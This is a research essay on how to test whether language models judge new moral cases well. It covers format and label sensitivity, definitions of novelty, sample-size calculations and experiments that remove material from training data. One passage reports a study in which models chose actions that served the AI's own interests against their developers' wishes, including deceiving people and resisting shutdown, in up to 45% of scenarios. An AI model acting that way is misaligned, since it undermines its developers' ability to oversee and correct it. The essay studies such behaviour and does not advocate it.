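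Some of this instability is harmless, so that conclusion is too strong. The researchers also looked at pairs of groups that differ in only one respect. They counted a choice as changed unless the model gave the same answer in the original format and in the altered format under both sets of labels. Random guessing would give 75% on this measure. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average was 70% when the groups differed in gender and 59% when they differed in age or fitness, but 22% when they differed in number and 16% when one consisted of people and the other of pets. A model with no preference between saving a man and saving a woman still has to pick one, and its choice may depend on the label. This is not a moral mistake, and many people would consider an indifferent model better than one that consistently favored men.

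Llama 3.1 70B was much steadier on the comparisons where most people have a clear view. Even there, labeling the first option "Case 2" and the second "Case 1" changed 54% of its choices between people and pets and 73% of its choices between larger and smaller groups.

The researchers also asked simpler questions, in which one option kills people and the other spares them, and report high accuracy across formats. The models could therefore follow the instructions, but they had trouble when values competed.

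The Moral Machine has been famous for years, but many of the 50,000 computer-generated combinations of victims probably never appeared in any text. Like the dilemmas that Fränken and colleagues generated from templates, these cases are probably new in wording but familiar in structure, though the researchers did not check this.

The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2025, and most of those in the table are older. Larger models appear more stable in the table, though Llama 3.1 70B is also newer than the others. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay by a researcher whose lab studies the moral competence of language models, emphasizes how much AI systems have improved over the last seven or eight years. A label effect found in Llama 2 may have mostly disappeared from current models. Balancing the order and labels of the options is still worthwhile,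 because a test that keeps them fixed can't show whether they affect the answers.

### The same quarrel told another way

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on more realistic material, posts from early 2025 on the forum r/AmItheAsshole. Each model blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts in 11 ways that were supposed to leave the conflict unchanged. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

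Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Repetition alone would have about the same effect, since the models gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when asked the same question again. Changing the point of view, by retelling each story either as a first-person account without the forum's jargon or as a third-person story about "the main person", changed 24.3% of the verdicts. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but changed with the point of view.

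Some edits added a sentence meant to sway the model. The model was more likely to blame narrators who mentioned that other people disapproved or admitted to having reacted this way before. Insisting that they had done nothing wrong often had the same effect. Not all of these shifts are errors, since admitting to a pattern of such behavior adds a fact that a careful human judge might well take into account.

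The largest effects came from how the researchers asked for the verdict. One version asked for the explanation before the verdict, another moved the instructions to a separate system message, and a third gave the model the story with no instructions. The two versions with instructions produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases, and all three agreed in 35.7%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary posts. The researchers gave each of the four verdicts a quarter of the sample, including the least stable one, that no one was at fault. Models given no instructions replied in free-form prose, which GPT-4.1-mini then sorted into the same categories. Two people who sorted 100 such replies agreed only 66.1% of the time, so some of the disagreement between versions comes from the sorting. They agreed 88.7% of the time when deciding only whether a reply blamed the narrator.

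The verdicts may have changed with point of view because the form of the account was unfamiliar to the model, rather than the moral situation. The researchers point out that a casual first-person account and a formal third-person one can contain the same moral facts and still come from very different parts of the training distribution. The training data probably contains far more forum posts about such quarrels than third-person summaries of them. The researchers didn't measure how unusual each version was for the model, for example by its surprisal, so their results can't show whether the more unusual versions were the ones that changed verdicts.

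An effect of this size could easily be mistaken for a failure on new moral cases. Suppose a model agrees with a panel on 80 of 100 familiar cases written as forum posts, and a researcher then tests it on 100 new cases that are no harder for it but are written as third-person stories. If the change in form alters 24% of its verdicts, whether or not they were correct, the model loses about 19 correct verdicts and gains at most 5. Its agreement with the panel falls to between 61 and 66 cases, and the researcher reports a drop of at least 14 points on new cases. The true effect of form might be smaller, because some of the 24% would have changed if the researcher had asked the same questions again.

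Ambiguity can produce a similar false result. In all four models, rewriting a case changed the verdict more often when the model's answers on that case were already inconsistent (correlations of 0.37 to 0.71). Since people often disagree about unusual cases, a model's verdicts on them would probably be less stable even if its training data included hundreds of similar stories.

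## How could one test whether a moral case is new to a model?

On present evidence, none of the five definitions of novelty meets all four requirements. The table gives a mark and a reason for each.

| A case is new if it ... | Sorts cases into new and familiar | Computable before anyone scores a verdict | Predicts worse verdicts where people disagree equally | Follows moral differences and ignores wording |
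|---|---|---|---|---|
| has never appeared word for word | No. A changed name makes any story new | Yes, if the training text is open to search | No. With almost no familiar cases, there is nothing to compare | No. Moving the surprise party to Sunday makes it new |
| lies outside the convex hull | No, except in spaces with few variables | In principle, but the calculation needs every training point | No. Easy and hard cases both lie outside | No for one-hot codes. Elsewhere it depends on the map |
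| lies far away in representation space | Yes, with a cut-off | Yes, if the researcher has the activations and fixes the layer and metric | Untested on moral verdicts. Distance predicted errors in image networks | Partly. Typos raise some scores, and collapse hides moral differences |
| has no match in the training text | Yes, with a rule for what counts as a match | Yes for open text, though a sample can miss matches | Untested on moral verdicts. Reworded duplicates raised scores on one of two reasoning benchmarks | Partly. A search by meaning can confuse Moore and Gottlieb's two stories |
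| combines familiar features for the first time | Yes, if researchers count small combinations | Yes, if they fix the feature list and label the text first | Untested. It should, where features interact | Yes, as far as the feature list is right |

The last three definitions are usable but untested on moral verdicts. A researcher could test all three in one experiment by comparing the same verdicts with a novelty score from each definition.

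### Scoring novelty before collecting verdicts

The researcher first chooses a model and fixes the settings of the novelty score, then scores every candidate case and puts the scores in a dated file that others can inspect. No one asks the model for a verdict until these steps are done.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) has a simple example of a fixed cut-off. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to give the distance from unnamed places such as "City 50337" to well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. On other cities in that range, the model was off by 283 kilometers on average, and it did worse on closer cities. The cut-off came from a map, so nobody could move it afterwards to fit the errors.

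There is no universally accepted way to measure the distance between moral cases. It therefore helps to choose two distance measures in advance, one based on the tested model's own activations and one based on a different model's sentence embeddings. The cases on which the two measures disagree will matter later.

The researcher then sorts the cases by distance and splits them into groups, such as near, middle and far thirds. Ordinary collections of dilemmas may contain few far cases, so someone may have to write more by combining features that rarely occur together.

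### Making the groups comparable

If the far cases are longer, use rarer words or divide people more, any of those differences could cause a drop in agreement. In a study of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired each sentence of interest with a random one of the same length and similar average word frequency. A researcher could pair stories the same way, and also require that the panel's majority be about the same size for both stories in a pair. All the stories should use the same point of view, since changing it altered about a quarter of verdicts in the forum study.

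Measuring disagreement takes more people than researchers often recruit. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments on 300 scenarios from 101 people, who could blame the act, support it or stay neutral. The scenarios were split among six groups, so about 17 people judged each one. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him, which fits 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17. With so few judges, the true level of support could plausibly be from about 36% to 78%.

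A far case on which 17 people happened to agree may therefore be more divisive than it looked. If far cases usually are more divisive, matching on such rough figures will remove only part of the difference. With 100 judges per case, the margin of error shrinks to about ten percentage points either way, and a second panel can check the match. For 500 cases, each panel needs 50,000 judgments, or 1,000 people judging 50 cases each.

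The model should judge each case under several wordings. MINT Lab cites a study of 20 models in which the best ones gave consistent answers only 60–80% of the time across different wordings of the same dilemma. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked each question in eight formats, which combined four small variations in syntax with both orders of the answers. A researcher can average over such formats to get one score per case, counting the eight formats of one story as a single case.

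### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a model agrees with the panel's majority on 85% of near cases and 75% of far ones. The usual formula for the number of cases per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The bracket measures the chance variation in each group. About 250 cases per group are therefore enough, but detecting a smaller drop takes many more.

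| Agreement on near cases | Agreement on far cases | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 65% | 70 |
| 85% | 75% | 247 |
| 85% | 80% | 902 |

With 50 cases per group, the size of the test set in the study that trained Qwen3 on moral theories, the researcher could reliably detect only a fall from 85% to about 61% or lower. With 250 per group, even if the researcher found no difference, the real drop could be as large as about six points.

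These figures assume that the cases are independent. Morlat and colleagues' 300 scenarios are 50 variants of each of six actions, such as euthanasia or lying for one's own benefit, and a model that misjudges one variant is likely to misjudge others. If each case comes in m variants whose results have a correlation of ρ, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 5.9, and the 300 scenarios are worth about 51 independent ones.

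The model also has to do well on familiar cases, because otherwise its agreement can't fall much on new ones. When Morlat and colleagues asked open models directly for verdicts on their scenarios, the models matched the majority about 30% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

Once the verdicts are in, the researcher can use every case at once by fitting

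log-odds of agreement = a + b × distance + c × disagreement + d × length + e × word frequency

A clearly negative b means agreement falls as distance increases, after allowing for the other three. Fitting the formula separately for each novelty score shows which score best predicts errors.

### Taking a family of cases out of the training data

Even a well-matched comparison uses different stories for the near and far groups, and the stories may differ in ways nobody thought to match. With an open model, a researcher can keep the test cases the same and change the training data, as the search-engine study did with queries. They could, for example, remove every text in which someone donates sperm, eggs or a womb to a relative, train a model on what remains, and compare it with a model trained on all the data, using the insemination case and others like it.

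The first difficulty is finding the texts to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and in one version a trained classifier reviewed some of them. A list could find texts about sperm donation, which has its own vocabulary, but betraying a friend's confidence has no such vocabulary. The relevant text may also be a single scene in a long novel. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work showing that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents removes too much.

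*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), a study of grammar learning, used a deliberately broad filter that accepted false positives and then inspected a random sample of the remaining text by hand. Dai and colleagues skipped that inspection and concede that they don't know how much their filter missed.

The removal itself can harm a model, so a third model should lose an equal amount of random text. The effect of removing the family is then

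(drop on family cases) − (drop on other moral cases)

where each drop is the randomly reduced model's agreement with the panel minus the agreement of the model that lost the family. If agreement falls from 84% to 72% on family cases and from 85% to 83% on the rest, the effect is 10 points.

### What models still infer after a removal

In the closest experiment to this one, Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents that a list of terms flagged as discussing AI or hostile non-human minds, and replaced them with repeated documents from the rest. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests against its developers' wishes. The unfiltered model chose that action 45% of the time and the filtered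 one 31%. On 1,503 further questions drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

The filtered model's training data contained little about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, but the model still chose those actions in almost a third of the scenarios. It may have generalized from stories about people who lie or cling to power, or it may have misinterpreted the question. Tice and colleagues trained one model on each version of the data, and their error bars reflect only variation across the eight question formats, so part of the gap between the models could come from variation between training runs.

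*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) compares several levels of removal from Persian training text. When the researchers removed only the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, the model still got many of the facts right. It did worse when they removed every sentence that mentioned the fact's subject, which took out 8.5% of the tokens. Removing 7.8% at random did not cause this drop. Researchers could remove a family of moral cases in similar stages, starting with exact copies, then retellings, then every story about relatives who donate. The stage at which the model's verdicts get worse would show how closely training text has to resemble a case for the model to use it.

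In the grammar study, Dai and colleagues also looked for the text that makes up for missing examples of a pattern. They trained small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested 15 grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's preference without retraining the model each time. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained without them.

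Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing matched random sentences did, by a median of about 12 points, and this held for every pattern and all five models. The influential sentences shared few more words with the test sentences than random sentences did, but they were closer in structure, meeting some of the conditions that define a pattern at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Some of the largest drops were on patterns the models had barely learned, and these drops may reflect the narrow templates used to write the test sentences.

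If moral learning works similarly, a model without any texts about sperm donation within families could still learn to judge the insemination case from stories about a father who gives his son a kidney, or a couple who adopt a nephew. *Connecting the Dots* demonstrates this kind of inference with a model trained only on the distances between "City 50337" and other cities. The model could report that City 50337 was Paris, though no training example named it.

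*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* gives another reason to expect this. It found that, in 14 models, the components that changed a moral answer were the same ones the models used to judge etiquette, prudence and taste, and the models relied on them about equally for each. Removing one family of moral cases from the training data would leave all the practice in judging etiquette, prudence and taste.

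O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in few documents, such as laboratory techniques, and poorly for general tendencies, such as following a set of principles. The drop from 45% to 31% in the AI experiment suggests that filtering can weaken tendencies too, though it doesn't remove them. Moral verdicts are probably closer to general tendencies, so removing one family of cases would most likely have a small effect. That would be evidence that models generalize across families.

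### The cost, and cheaper versions

Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to train each model. Testing one family of cases would require three models: one trained on all the data, one trained without the family, and one trained without an equal amount of random text. Training each five times to average out chance would take 300,000 hours, or $600,000 at an assumed two dollars an hour. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models in about 5,700 hours, but each had 67 million parameters, probably too few to follow a moral story.

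Removing the family only from the fine-tuning data takes far less compute but is a narrower test. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all seven models tested before any fine-tuning already distinguished five kinds of moral content from ordinary social norms. Later training changed this existing structure. A model fine-tuned without the donation cases has therefore still been trained on text about them, and the experiment tests only whether a lesson taught on some families carries over to another.

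Deleting knowledge from a trained model has a similar gap. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that after a model was made to unlearn one text, similar texts, including rewordings of the same question, influenced it almost as much as before.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a part, called a sink, that holds one topic and can be switched off. With its Harry Potter sink off, the model did about as well on the books as a model retrained without them, and it continued the first book's opening sentence with a report about a city council. Switching off sinks could replace many training runs, but moral cases may be harder to isolate this way, because few families of them have names found almost nowhere else, as the Harry Potter books do.

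Selecting training text by date avoids the need for a topic filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to check whether models trained only on old text know about later events. Frozen embryos would be new to such a model by any definition of "new". But the model would not know what an embryo freezer is, and it would have learned the moral views of 1913, so any disagreement with a present-day panel could have several causes.

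### Reading the four outcomes

Suppose the test produces the results in this table, with invented numbers that match the drop from 85% to 75%.

| | Verdict agrees with the panel | Verdict disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | 213 | 37 |
| Far from the training data | 188 | 62 |

Agreement falls as distance increases, but 37 of the 99 errors are on cases classified as familiar. Someone who used distance to flag likely errors would miss more than a third of them.

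Both memory and good judgment would produce a correct verdict on a near case, such as the surprise party. To tell them apart, the researcher can change the one detail that matters, as in the version where the wife had begged for no party, and see whether the verdict changes accordingly.

The 37 errors on near cases need more careful interpretation. Some may come from training text that expresses a view the panel rejects, and others from a misleading phrase. But if the distances were computed from the tested model's own activations, some errors may reflect collapse, in which the model fails to distinguish a new case from an old one.

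This is why it helps to fix a second distance measure from outside the model. Cases that are near on the model's own measure but far on the outside one may be examples of collapse, and the researcher can list them before seeing any verdict. If errors are unusually common among them, collapse is a good explanation. If errors are no more common there than among cases that are near on both measures, the mistakes have some other cause. Moving a case from "near" to "far" because the model got it wrong would break the second requirement.

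Correct verdicts on far cases are the best evidence of generalization that the test can give, although a model may get any single case right by luck. A model that approves of everything would pass the insemination case but fail Moore and Gottlieb's other version, in which the father insists on secret sex. Each far case should therefore come with a close variant that has the opposite verdict. A case may also seem far only because the search missed something related.

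The 62 errors on far cases are the failures people worry about, but the model may have made some of them because it lost track of the facts in a strange story. To check, the researcher can ask it who the child's genetic father is, or add a sentence explaining how clinics obtain consent. If its verdict then matches the panel's, the model probably lacked information or had misread the story. If the verdict stays wrong, and an otherwise identical model trained on such cases gets the case right, novelty is the most likely cause.

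### If nobody knows the right answer

A critic can object that the test depends on an answer key, which a truly new moral case can't have. Nobody can say that the model is wrong about a case until people have settled it, and by then the case isn't new.

Much of this objection rests on confusing cases that are new to the model with cases that are new to people. If researchers remove donation within a family from the training data, it becomes new to the model, though fertility doctors and families have already dealt with it. Researchers can also choose a type of case on which 95% of a panel agrees. The objection is stronger for cases that nobody has faced, such as killing someone whom doctors can restore from yesterday's backup. Three replies each partly address the objection for such cases.

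The simplest option is to ask a panel of people. The majority answer shows how people tend to judge the case, though they are extrapolating too if the case is new. Their answers can also be incomplete. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and 11 models raised about 100 cases, and counted 5,748 that only the models raised and 2,542 that only the people raised. Another language model did the counting, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. But a model that disagrees with the panel may have noticed something the panel missed.

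People who can't say whether an act is permissible may still agree on which of two acts is worse. Few would hesitate to say that killing someone whose backup is ten years old is worse than killing someone whose backup is a day old. A researcher can collect such pairs, keep those on which at least 90% of a panel agrees, and count how often the model orders them the same way. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Chronologic*, which tests how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930, because many of their questions have several correct answers. They scored each response by comparing it pairwise with several real answers and with strong wrong ones, which allows for partial credit. A model that condemns both killings and a model that excuses both could order them identically, so ordering pairs correctly doesn't show which acts a model considers permissible.

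Checking whether a model's answers are consistent doesn't require a panel. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) does this for chess positions and forecasts, where a right answer exists but is hard to know. A single contradiction is enough to show that a model's decisions can't be fully trusted, but proving that a model never contradicts itself is usually infeasible. In the backup case, for example, a model should give the same verdict whether the killing happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

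Passing such a check is weak evidence, because models can be consistently wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and Gondara (2026) tested two families of leading models on financial questions that have correct answers. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across altered versions of the question, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Nearly half of all the errors would therefore have passed a test that required perfect consistency.

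In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) let a model label moral examples so that the labels fit together, with no human answers. The results beat those of ordinary chatbots on two moral benchmarks. But they could establish this only by comparing the labels with the benchmarks' own answers, which exist because people had already judged those cases. For the backup case, a model could be consistent and order every pair as the panel does, yet still draw the line between permissible and wrong in a different place. None of these methods would show whether the model or the panel was mistaken.
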